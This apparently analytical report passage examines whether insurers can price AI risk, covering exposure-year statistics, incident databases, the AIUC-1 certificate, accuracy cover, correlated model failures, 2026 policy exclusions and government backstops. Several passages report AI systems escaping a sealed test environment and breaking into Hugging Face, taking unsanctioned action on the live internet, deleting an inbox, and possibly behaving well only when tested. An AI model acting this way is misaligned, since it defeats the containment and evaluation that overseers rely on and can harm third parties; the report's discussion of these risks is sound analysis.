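Losses also have to be small enough for insurers to pay, but a law can limit insurers' losses even for a very dangerous technology. The Price-Anderson Act did this by capping liability and charging every reactor owner. A special pool took over the nuclear accident risk that ordinary insurers excluded, which gave the pool a reason to inspect. Cyber insurers limited their losses by excluding state-sponsored attacks and attacks on critical infrastructure. They then had no financial reason of their own to prevent these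 worst attacks, and no comparable pool took over the risk.

To improve safety, insurers must gain more from prevention than from a legal defence, and cyber insurance shows why most clearly. Lawyers had a smaller role in nuclear insurance because the Price-Anderson Act settled in advance who was liable for a reactor accident. Mutual ownership also helped, but it was not essential, since a pool of commercial insurers inspected reactors too.

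Compulsory cover was useful for a similar reason, since a reactor owner could not escape inspection by going uninsured or finding a less strict insurer. Cyber customers could do both, so insurers that asked difficult questions risked losing business. The factory mutuals did not need a legal requirement because their members saved so much money by staying. For cyber insurers, agreement on a few basic controls may partly substitute for a legal requirement, provided that a company without those controls cannot easily find cover.

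## Loss data and inspection for AI

Wrong answers, data leaks and copyright disputes involving AI are common enough to produce claims, which insurers could use to estimate the risk. A company whose chatbot misstates a refund policy, for example, may owe a customer a few hundred dollars. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could contribute to thousands of deaths, but AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, so an insurer would have to judge that risk from tests, near misses and what engineers understand about how models fail.

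### What a clean record proves

An insurer that has paid no claims can't assume that the risk is zero. Suppose every customer has the same yearly probability p of a loss, and one customer's loss tells us nothing about another's. If the insurer has covered its customers for a total of n years (n exposure-years), the probability that it has seen no losses is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The insurer can reject any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, pn can be at most about 3, and the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate is about

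3/n

Data leaks from customer-service chatbots are an example of a common harm. If an insurer covers 3,000 companies for a year and none has a leak, the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If each leak costs $200,000, the insurer should expect to pay no more than $200 a year per company. In practice some companies would have leaks, so the insurer could estimate the rate itself and not only an upper limit. Thirty leaks would put the rate at about 1 percent, with a likely range of 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

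Suppose five frontier developers operate for three years without causing a catastrophe. That is only 15 exposure-years, so the upper bound on the rate of catastrophes is 1 in 5 a year per developer. For a catastrophe costing $10 billion, the expected loss could be as high as $2 billion a year per developer. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $10 million. The record does not show which figure is closer to the truth, and the five developers would need 600 years without a catastrophe to bring the bound down to 1 in 1,000.

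Nuclear insurers had the same difficulty, even with much more experience to draw on. American reactors had run for 517 reactor-years by early 1981. Even without an accident, that record would have given an upper bound of about 1 in 170 on the chance of an accident per reactor-year. This is too high to choose between the 1 in 400 implied by the premiums and the government's estimate of 1 in 20,000.

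AI experience also goes out of date faster. A rough way to allow for this is to multiply past exposure by a weight w, between 0 and 1, for each year that has gone by. With m customers a year, the useful total can never exceed

m + mw + mw² + … = m / (1 − w)

If w is one half, five developers never accumulate more than 10 useful exposure-years, and the bound stays at 30 percent or more however long they avoid disaster. The 3,000 companies with chatbots can provide up to 6,000 exposure-years, because they add so much new experience each year. Insurers can therefore keep up with changes in common harms by collecting new claims, but they can learn very little about catastrophes from a clean record.

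The right weight depends on what has changed. Slides from the Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) describe two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, a model's inputs start to differ from its training data, as when a lender uses its tool on a new group of applicants. In concept drift, the right answer for the same input changes, as when fraudsters change their methods. An AI developer may also replace the model, or a customer may give it a tool that lets it send money. The formula is also less reliable if many customers use the same model, because their 3,000 clean years are partly repeated observations of one product.

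Weil thinks insurers can handle rapid change with ordinary one-year policies that cover everything a developer does. The insurer would reassess the developer after a significant change, such as a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights, or capabilities beyond those it had evaluated. This would keep the contract up to date, but the insurer would still need evidence about the new model.

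### Incident data in 2026

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026). A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, uses a broader automated search and recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, AI News reports.

The two collections also define incidents differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the first includes alleged harms and near harms, while the OECD counts events that led to particular kinds of harm and lists hazards separately. Because companies and victims report so few incidents, it treats a database's count as a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, even if the database overcounts some incidents.

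An insurer can't turn these counts into a rate without knowing how much people used the systems. The 55 percent rise in 2025 could mean that AI became more dangerous, that more people used it or that journalists covered it more. Hartford couldn't calculate a rate from its national counts of boiler explosions either, because nobody knew how many boilers there were.

The databases also leave out much of what an insurer needs to know. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with companies' disclosures to investors. It warns that databases built on media coverage miss unreported incidents and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Its data did not show what the incidents cost. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) says that public databases mostly describe incidents in general terms, while developers' internal reports are closed to outsiders. An insurer that doesn't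 know how a chatbot leaked data can't tell which precaution would have prevented the leak.

Court records fill only some of the gaps in loss data. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that many cases settle out of court and others take years. An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, may also seem to work normally while producing plausible but wrong results, so its owner may not discover the loss for a long time.

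Insurers also need to know what an average claim costs, and CSIS argues that AI has no stable average. It contrasts the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's bad advice cost Air Canada with Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But these are different kinds of loss, and another of its examples is a third kind, the $25 million that the engineering firm Arup lost to criminals who used deepfakes to impersonate executives. An insurer could price each kind separately, but would then have fewer claims from which to estimate each price. American fire insurers had this problem with their 584 types of property, which they cut to 26.

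Insurers still have little loss data of their own on AI. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had AI-related losses (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The survey doesn't show how common these losses are, because a professional with one affected customer counts the same as one with many. By June 2026, researchers had documented a ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out without a human operator, but the cyber insurer Resilience had not yet seen such attacks in its claims (Risk & Insurance, *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far*, 2026). Resilience's customers have average revenues of about $2 billion, so smaller companies may fare differently.

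Better reporting could improve this record. CSIS proposes a confidential database modelled on one in American aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of near-miss reports a year in return for some protection from punishment. CSIS would also make it compulsory to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act also requires providers of models it considers to pose systemic risks to report serious incidents.

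Near misses are particularly useful where losses are rare. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A detailed record of how this happened could help insurers before a similar failure causes a large loss. Insurers would still have to estimate how close each near miss came to disaster. Nuclear experts using much the same near misses produced estimates of the accident rate that differed by a factor of thirty, even though they understood how a reactor worked.

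### What the insurer cannot see

Boiler inspectors could climb inside a boiler, but an AI insurer may not know which model its customer uses. CSIS calls this information gap the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI. It cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, which found that insurers collected little data on customers' use of AI and based their answers mostly on opinion.

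Frontier developers have also become less open. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 out of 100, according to ComplexDiscovery. Stanford found that developers test their models for safety but rarely publish results that outsiders can compare, AI News reports.

Secrecy need not prevent insurance, because a developer could show an insurer its test results in confidence. But the insurer would need experts to interpret the results and enough access to check them. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which concluded that insurers can't evaluate frontier models. Some developers restrict access to their strongest models, and many public tests have become so easy that they can't distinguish between those models. Insurers must therefore "price uncertainty rather than risk".

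### Can tests replace claims?

Trout thinks people exaggerate the problem of AI's missing loss history. Every new technology lacks one, and he argues that insurers can get data on AI more easily than they could on early nuclear reactors. Testers can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, a practice called red-teaming, but nobody could melt down a working reactor for the same purpose. Insurers also already know what some of the consequences cost, such as an intellectual property lawsuit.

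For a common harm, the calculation might look like this:

Expected yearly claims = U × f × h × C

Here U is the number of times customers use the system, f is the chance that it fails on any one use, h is the share of failures that lead to a claim, and C is the average cost of a claim. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year and gives a seriously wrong answer in one of every 1,000. If one in 100 of those answers leads to a $500 claim, the insurer should expect ten claims a year, costing $5,000 in total.

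Tests can help estimate the failure rate f, though testers who try to make a system fail will find a higher rate than ordinary customers do. Tests provide little information about h, which depends on whether customers notice mistakes, lose money and complain. An insurer could start with a cautious guess at h and correct it as claims arrive. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, 2026) proposes pricing agents' risks from records of their tool use, but does not estimate how often real customers would make a claim.

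Weil would also base premiums on how much computing power a developer used in training and how widely it deployed the model. The insurer would charge more where the evidence was unclear, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to evaluate. He notes that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of losses.

William Merrill's electrical laboratory also tested products when insurers had little claims history, but its engineers knew what started electrical fires. AI tests can replace claims history only to the extent that testers know which failures to look for and how those failures cause harm.

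### The AIUC-1 certificate

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has built a certificate for AI agents around such tests. Its standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Companies meet them through 130 controls, half of them mandatory, according to Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*. He writes for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate and uses it to attract customers. He describes four stages, which usually take four to eight weeks:

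1. An assessment establishes what the agent can do and where its safeguards fall short of the standard.
2. The company fixes those gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it will leak data, invent facts, misuse its tools or produce harmful answers.
4. An auditor reviews the test results and the other evidence.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial regulators) in July 2026, gives the example of a company whose agent might issue an unauthorized refund. The company would have to show that it restricts the agent to approved tools, limits its transactions and keeps records of its actions. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. Even if the agent misunderstood a request, a limit on refunds would cap the loss.

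The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats the technical tests every three months, and an auditor reviews the controls each year. AIUC can also update the standard every quarter. This schedule suits a changing technology better than a yearly questionnaire, but a company could change its model the day after a test. AIUC advises financial companies to reassess an agent when its model, instructions, tools or permissions change.

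AIUC requires the certificate before it provides cover. ElevenLabs became the first company with a policy backed by AIUC-1 after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It called the results proof of robustness but did not say how many tests its agents had failed. If AIUC divided the tests evenly, each category had about 417. Even if the agents passed them all, by the 3/n formula the failure rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 0.7 percent in any one category. The test results are useful information about a voice agent's everyday mistakes, but they don't provide a yearly claim rate.

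AIUC-1 covers catastrophes in much less detail. Only two of its requirements directly concern large-scale misuse, one for cyberattacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. Under each, the company must "implement or document guardrails". Neither requires outside tests, although a company could include these dangers in tests that other parts of the standard require.

Critics also question who controls the process. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to certify. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, conducts the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it makes that decision itself after reviewing the auditor's work.

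AIUC's co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that AI needs independent testers like those that crash-test cars. But unlike the highway safety institute, AIUC gets business from the companies it certifies. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each claim AIUC itself would pay. ElevenLabs quotes Kvist as saying that "leading insurers" offer cover to certified companies, which suggests that these insurers bear at least some of the risk. They could give AIUC a reason to certify carefully by refusing to rely on its certificate if losses were high, as fire insurers could with the electrical laboratory's label.

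No published evidence yet shows that certified agents cause fewer losses. AIUC and ElevenLabs describe tests and safeguards, but neither gives claim rates for certified agents and similar uncertified ones. It is also early for such a comparison. If 2 percent of uncertified agents caused a claim each year, an insurer would need about 150 certified agent-years without a claim before it could be confident that certified agents did better. Careful companies may be the first to seek certification, just as careful owners were keen to have their boilers inspected, so a lower claim rate might not be due to certification.

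### Insuring a model's accuracy

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, insures a narrower risk that it can measure more directly. Since 2018 it has covered companies' losses when an AI model performs worse than promised. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re first looks for weaknesses in how the company builds and monitors the model, such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses records of the model's past performance to estimate the chance that it will miss its target.

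The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives examples of such targets from Mosaic, an insurer that works with Munich Re and offers cover of up to €15 million. A valuation model might have to come within 10 percent of a property's sale price, or a fraud detector might have to catch at least 98 percent of fraudulent transactions. The policy pays if the model misses its agreed target.

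Past performance can be good evidence for this type of cover. If a fraud detector caught 9,850 of 10,000 past frauds, its success rate was 98.5 percent, and chance alone would rarely move that figure by more than about a quarter of a percentage point. The insurer could be fairly confident about a 98 percent guarantee if future frauds resembled past ones. If the detector had caught 197 of only 200 frauds, its measured success rate would be the same, but its true rate could easily be 97 percent.

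The insurer gets another observation from each prediction, so it does not have to wait years for accidents. The Casualty Actuarial Society's slides describe such cover as insurance for a portfolio of predictions with a statistical error rate. Munich Re says the cover suits frequent, small losses.

In another of its examples, a bank replaces its human property valuers with an AI model. Munich Re reviews the model and then pays for losses from mistakes that a human valuer would not have made. The bank can check each valuation against a sale price or a valuer's judgment. No comparable check exists for a single decision that a general-purpose agent makes partway through a long task.

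Munich Re says that a model's quality and stability determine the premium, so a better model costs less to insure, whereas Fitch's boiler formula charged careful and careless owners the same. Some of the policies pay without a finding of legal liability, so the insurer has less to gain from lawyers who can make fault harder to prove. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the product already had claims experience, but the newspaper gives no loss figures. Munich Re does not show that the cover made insured models more accurate.

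### Defects a test can miss

A boiler inspector who found a badly corroded plate could see the defect and knew why it was dangerous. Engineers can examine the numbers inside an AI model, but they can't reliably tell from them what the model will try to do. They have to rely largely on its behaviour, and a model with harmful aims might behave well because it detects that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind would not solve this, because the 3/n formula assumes that tests resemble real use, and that assumption fails if the model can tell them apart.

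Even without deception, tests can miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 0.6 percent chance of appearing in 5,835 random tests. It would happen about 100 times a year in a system that handles 100 million conversations a year. Red-teamers do better than random testing because they look for weaknesses, but they can look only for failures they have thought of. Limebear says that each AIUC-1 simulation is based on a real incident, which makes the tests realistic but less likely to reveal a kind of failure that has never happened.

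In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs, or about 8 percent, according to CSIS. The tests exposed a serious problem before it caused much harm, as Trout would hope. But a smaller set of tests could easily have missed it, which is a reason to distrust a clean result. If each run had an 8 percent chance of showing the behaviour, ten runs would have shown nothing about 43 percent of the time.

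In a May 2026 report, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour by agents from all the major developers, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*. An insurer cannot tell from this count how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

Reading a model's written reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. AIUC warns that this reasoning may not reflect the steps the model took, so it recommends relying on records of inputs, permissions, tool use and results. Such records can show what an agent did, but often not why. A Casualty Actuarial Society article describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta. Investigators had trouble reconstructing what happened because the records were sparse and an agent can behave differently when given the same task again.

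More realistic tests would help. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, defines field testing as observing what happens when human testers use an application in realistic settings. Field tests could reveal mistakes that laboratory tests miss, such as those caused by confusing instructions or unusual data, but they would not produce enough exposure-years to measure how often catastrophes occur.

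A model's hidden aims are more like the undetectable crack that caused the Brockton explosion than like a corroded plate. Boiler builders could switch to a different joint, but engineers do not yet have an equivalent AI design that reliably rules out harmful aims.

An insurer can still inspect the precautions around a model, such as whether a company limits an agent's spending, restricts its access to data and can shut it down. These controls reduce many common losses, whatever caused the model's mistake. Weil argues that better security, containment and monitoring also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That is plausible, but a control that prevents false refunds may do nothing to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, and a highly capable model might get around its containment.

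Insurers also need to know how much such precautions reduce the risk. Trout and colleagues, who hope to supply this knowledge through AIUC, admit that frontier systems still lack good risk models. For common harms, an insurer can compare claims before and after it introduces a precaution and see whether the savings cover the cost. For a catastrophe, it has no reliable estimate of the probability with or without the precaution, so it can't calculate whether an inspection would pay for itself.

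## The size and correlation of AI losses

An insurer that knew the probability of every AI loss would still need enough money to pay the claims. This is much harder if all its customers have a loss at once than if a few have one each year. Thousands of companies now use the same few AI models, so a defect in one model could cause claims from many of them in the same week.

### Why pooling can fail

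An insurer pools risks so that low losses for some customers offset high losses for others. Suppose n customers each face the same risk. Let s be the standard deviation of one customer's yearly loss, which measures how far the loss typically is from its average. Let r be the correlation between any two customers' losses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

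The variance of the total loss (the square of its standard deviation) is ns² + n(n − 1)rs². The first term comes from the customers individually and the second from every pairing of one customer with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average loss per customer, and the square root of that is

standard deviation of the average loss = s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

For 10,000 customers with unrelated losses, this is 0.01s, so the insurer can predict its claims closely. If r is only 0.1, it is about 0.32s, the same as for ten customers with unrelated losses. Adding more customers barely reduces it, because a larger n shrinks only the second term under the root.

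Suppose each of the 10,000 companies has a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million. The insurer should expect $100 million of claims a year whatever the correlation. If the losses are unrelated, the standard deviation of the total is about $10 million, so $130 million would almost always cover the claims. If r is 0.1, the standard deviation is about $315 million, more than three times the expected claims.

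A small chance of a shared failure is enough to produce that correlation. Suppose all the companies use one model, and there is a 0.1 percent chance each year that it fails and costs each of them $1 million. Each company also has a 0.9 percent chance of a loss of its own. The total risk to each company is still about 1 percent, and r is about 0.1. The insurer pays about 90 claims, or $90 million, in a normal year, but $10 billion in a year when the model fails.

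The insurer would see almost no warning in its claims records, because normal years look the same as they would if the losses were unrelated. The shared failure adds only $10 million to expected yearly claims, so an insurer that ignored it could charge about 10 percent less than its rivals. That insurer would probably do well for decades, as some fire insurers did before the Chicago fire of 1871 ruined them.

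An insurer could reduce the danger by limiting how many of its customers depend on one model. If the 10,000 companies were split equally among four models that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall to about 0.16s and one model's failure would cost $2.5 billion. But an insurer that doesn't know which models its customers use can't set such a limit. A discount for using the safest model could increase the danger, since each customer would be less likely to have a loss but more of them would have one at the same time.

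Reinsurance helps only if the reinsurer's other risks are unrelated. If insurers in many countries have customers using the same model, a reinsurer that covers all those insurers takes on the same risk several times.

The right value of r depends on the type of failure. A model that invents a fact in one answer out of 1,000 will do so at different times for different customers, so most of the resulting claims should be nearly independent. A faulty update, or a newly discovered way around the model's safeguards, could affect all customers at once. One fault can also cause many losses for a single customer. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of defective goods and cause thousands of identical claims.

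CSIS says no insurer has yet credibly priced the risk of shared model failures. It expects AI losses to be more correlated than cyber losses, because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. That is true of many breaches, but ordinary software can also fail at many companies at once, as in the 2024 outage caused by the security company CrowdStrike, which CSIS mentions. Trout says that outage cost tens of billions of dollars worldwide. Cyber insurers have survived such events so far, partly because they kept their coverage limits low.

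### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, applied them to generative AI, which produces text, images, code and other content. They did this for the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's international think tank, and concluded that generative AI fails three of the nine:

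| Criterion | Finding for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Losses occur at random | Hard to judge without systematic ways to validate the systems |
| Maximum possible loss is bearable | **Fails:** bad code could disrupt many services at once |
| Average loss is moderate and predictable | **Fails:** losses could be large, and they vary widely by use |
| Losses are frequent enough to estimate | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
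| Insurer knows about as much as the customer | **Fails:** insurers struggle to check the systems and how customers manage them |
| Premiums are adequate and affordable | Uncertainty may price out small businesses |
| Coverage limits are acceptable | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
| Cover is consistent with public policy | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
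| Cover is legally permissible | Copyright, liability and AI laws are still changing |

CSIS names loss frequency as a failed criterion in one passage and average loss in another. In the original study, the failed criterion is average loss. The difference matters because estimates of frequency will improve as claims accumulate, but more claims will not make a very large loss smaller.

The Geneva Association (2026) acknowledges in its full report that the grading is subjective and open to debate. The risks it covers range from a chatbot's wrong answer to a failure across many hospitals. The association considers older kinds of AI, which do narrow tasks such as prediction and classification, relatively insurable. It thinks insurers can cover generative AI too, if they develop specialised policies and better ways to assess the risk.

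An insurer can still cover a risk that fails the test for maximum loss by setting a policy limit. Private insurers cover nuclear reactors up to a fixed sum, for example, even though an accident could cost more than they can bear. But an insurer with a $25 million limit has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $25 million or $25 billion.

CSIS argues that every other failure would become easier to repair if insurers could see how their customers use AI. This is convincing for average losses, which depend heavily on use, but less so for the maximum loss. An insurer that knew which models its customers used could avoid covering too many customers with the same one, but inspecting each customer's controls would not stop a shared model from failing.

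### The exclusions of 2026

Until recently, most business liability policies did not mention AI, so they may cover AI losses that insurers never priced. Lyons says coverage lawyers call this "silent AI". In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for businesses, more than 60 percent of those at medium-sized and large firms thought their policies already covered generative AI.

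In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes a general liability policy's cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. Another removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and a third applies to cover for a company's products and completed work.

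The insurer W.R. Berkley has a wider exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans. CSIS reports that it bars claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A company could therefore lose cover for a lawsuit because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved, even if it was not.

State regulators approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage, The Information reported in April 2026. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, by the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, cites an analysis of filings up to April 21 that found a lower rate, with just over 41 percent approved and less than 1 percent rejected. Regulators may still have been considering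 many of the rest, and the two counts may include different filings. Regulators seem to refuse few requests by either count.

We cannot tell from approvals how many customers have lost cover. Big “I” explains that insurers often file a form to have it available, then apply it only to certain customers or not at all. AIG, for example, said it had no plans to use its AI exclusion. In July 2026 an executive at Verisk, which owns the Insurance Services Office, did not know how many insurers had adopted the standard forms. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that there were 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by late August. That figure does not measure how many businesses the exclusions affect or how much cover those businesses lost.

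The exclusions have continued to spread. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that they were appearing in both general liability and professional policies, and that most customers had not checked. But insurers that exclude too much may lose business, and some may prefer to charge extra for AI. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026).

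According to Big “I”, about 40 percent of the generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay when a claim has used up the customer's first policy. This suggests that insurers are most worried about very large losses.

CSIS illustrates the loss of cover with a table that the Geneva Association adapted from the insurance broker Aon. The table matches 14 AI-related harms with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. It is poor evidence that insurers have recently withdrawn cover, because Aon's version dates from 2023, before the standard exclusions existed, and nobody would expect a policy to cover many of the combinations, such as patent infringement under employment insurance.

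Excluding AI losses from a policy removes the insurer's reason to inspect the customer's AI systems. It also gives the customer more reason to be careful, since the customer now bears the whole loss, provided it understands the exclusion and has enough money to lose. An exclusion might therefore make an ordinary company more careful in how it uses a chatbot. But if a developer's model could do more harm than the company is worth, neither the developer nor its insurer has enough at stake.

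Insurers may exclude AI agents next. CSIS reports that on July 10, 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed it was drafting exclusions for them. In a report that month, AIUC estimated that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was in policies that did not mention them and whose premiums did not account for the risk. AIUC sells explicit cover, so it benefits if insurers and customers worry about this, but the wording of older policies does leave doubt about whether they cover agents. For instance, a cyber policy might cover the acts of a "user" and define a user as an employee or contractor, which could leave out an agent that acted on its own.

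### How much cover can AI companies buy?

Specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover, but in small amounts. According to CSIS, AIUC offers up to $50 million per customer, and Armilla, which sells policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, offers up to $25 million. These limits would cover many ordinary mistakes by a business using AI, but only a small part of the losses a frontier developer could face.

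The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Kevin Kalinich of Aon, which arranged OpenAI's policy, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that supply AI models. He was concerned that a single mistake could cause 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

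Anthropic gave investors a similar warning when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. Zeballos-Roig, in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that the company said its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause. Companies list many remote dangers in such filings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence on its own. The copyright settlement is better evidence because it was an actual loss that exceeded the available insurance, even though it was far smaller than a catastrophe.

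Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent company's risks. A captive can help the parent set money aside and buy reinsurance, but without reinsurance the parent still bears the whole loss.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe. Under OpenAI's standard business terms, a customer can generally recover no more than it paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer paid $50,000 and a failure cost it $2 million, the customer or its insurer would bear the other $1.95 million. Several developers promise to cover intellectual property claims against their customers. For other harms, these limits mean one model failure could produce thousands of claims on customers' policies while the developer's own policy paid relatively little.

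### Losses beyond private insurance

Comparing past losses with existing limits shows how large a loss private insurance might cover. The figures for the terrorism programme and COVID-19 come from Weil, and those for NotPetya and September 11 come from Trout.

| Loss or limit | Amount |
|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policies | $25–50 million |
| OpenAI's reported cover | up to $300 million |
| Anthropic's copyright settlement | $1.5 billion |
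| NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, worldwide | about $10 billion |
| Insurers' losses from the attacks of September 11, 2001 | $32.5 billion |
| Yearly cap under the US terrorism insurance programme | $100 billion |
| COVID-19, United States only | about $16 trillion |

Private insurers can pay for separate accidents such as chatbot errors, small data leaks and many lawsuits. They could probably also pay for some billion-dollar losses, if enough insurers and reinsurers split them and the losses did not all have the same cause. Coverage limits are low in 2026 partly because insurers are uncertain about the risks, so the limits could rise as insurers learn more.

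For larger losses, the government could provide a backstop by promising to pay losses above what private insurers cover. After September 11, insurers restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Trout says major construction projects then stalled because lenders required the cover. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, under which the government shares the cost of very large attacks. Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after Irish Republican Army bombs damaged the City of London and reinsurers withdrew.

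CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop for catastrophic AI losses, with the industry paying up to a set amount first. Suppose insurers paid the first $20 billion of an AI disaster and 20 percent of anything above that, and the government paid the other 80 percent, up to total losses of $100 billion. For a $60 billion disaster, insurers would pay $28 billion and the government $32 billion. Insurers would owe at most $36 billion, a little more than they lost from the September 11 attacks.

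Under this scheme, insurers would still save money by preventing disasters, but they would save only 20 cents for each dollar of harm avoided above $20 billion. If the government gave its share of the cover away or sold it too cheaply, developers would not pay the full cost of the risk they created. One alternative is to charge every developer part of the cost after a disaster, as American law does with reactor owners. Weil says this would give each company a financial interest in how careful its rivals are.

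A backstop for AI would also need a rule for deciding when it applies. CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at a known site under a single regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. An official might have to decide whether thousands of separate losses came from the same AI failure, and billions of dollars for insurers would depend on that decision.

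Trout accepts that pooling does not work well for catastrophes. With only five developers in a pool, the standard deviation of the average loss would be 0.45 times that of a single developer's loss, even if their risks were unrelated. He argues that because insurers could not rely on pooling to control their losses, they would have a strong reason to study these risks and demand safeguards. This is a good argument for disasters an insurer expects to survive and pay for, but it does not apply to disasters that would destroy the insurer.

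Weil describes some losses as practically impossible to compensate. Such a loss might exceed any possible insurance, bankrupt whoever was responsible, or happen in a world where courts no longer functioned. A government could borrow far more than an insurer could raise, so it is uncertain how large a loss must be before nobody could cover it. But COVID-19 cost the United States 160 times the terrorism programme's yearly cap, and no payment could compensate people for their own deaths.

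To see why a premium is a poor guide to such losses, let p be the yearly probability of a disaster, D the harm it does and K the most the insurer can pay. Leaving out expenses and profit, the premium for that disaster is

p × (the smaller of D and K)

If p is 1 in 1,000 and K is $1 billion, the premium is $1 million, whether the disaster would cost $1 billion or $16 trillion. A precaution that halved the probability of the $16 trillion disaster would be worth $8 billion a year to society, but it would lower the premium by only $500,000. If nobody could enforce a claim after the disaster, the insurer would expect to pay nothing and would charge nothing for the risk.

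Competition would not correct this, because an insurer that charged for harm it could never pay for would lose customers to one that did not. Weil therefore thinks that insurers should have to disclose their assessments of extreme risks and be liable if those assessments are false, and that the government should continue to oversee those risks directly.

He would also have courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for near misses. If a developer's carelessness had created a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion of harm, a court could charge it the expected harm, $100 million. A large developer could pay that, so the threat would matter to it more than the threat of a trillion-dollar judgment. But the court would have to estimate the same probability that insurers struggle to estimate, and its answer might be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

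### Do the same precautions prevent catastrophes?

Weil's main reply is that insurers can reduce catastrophic risks without pricing them. He argues that largely the same precautions, such as containment and monitoring, protect against both insurable losses and catastrophes.

Containment fits his argument well. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, they escaped from a sealed test environment through an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain them. An insurer that had to pay for such break-ins would want stronger barriers, which would also make it harder for a model with more dangerous aims to escape.

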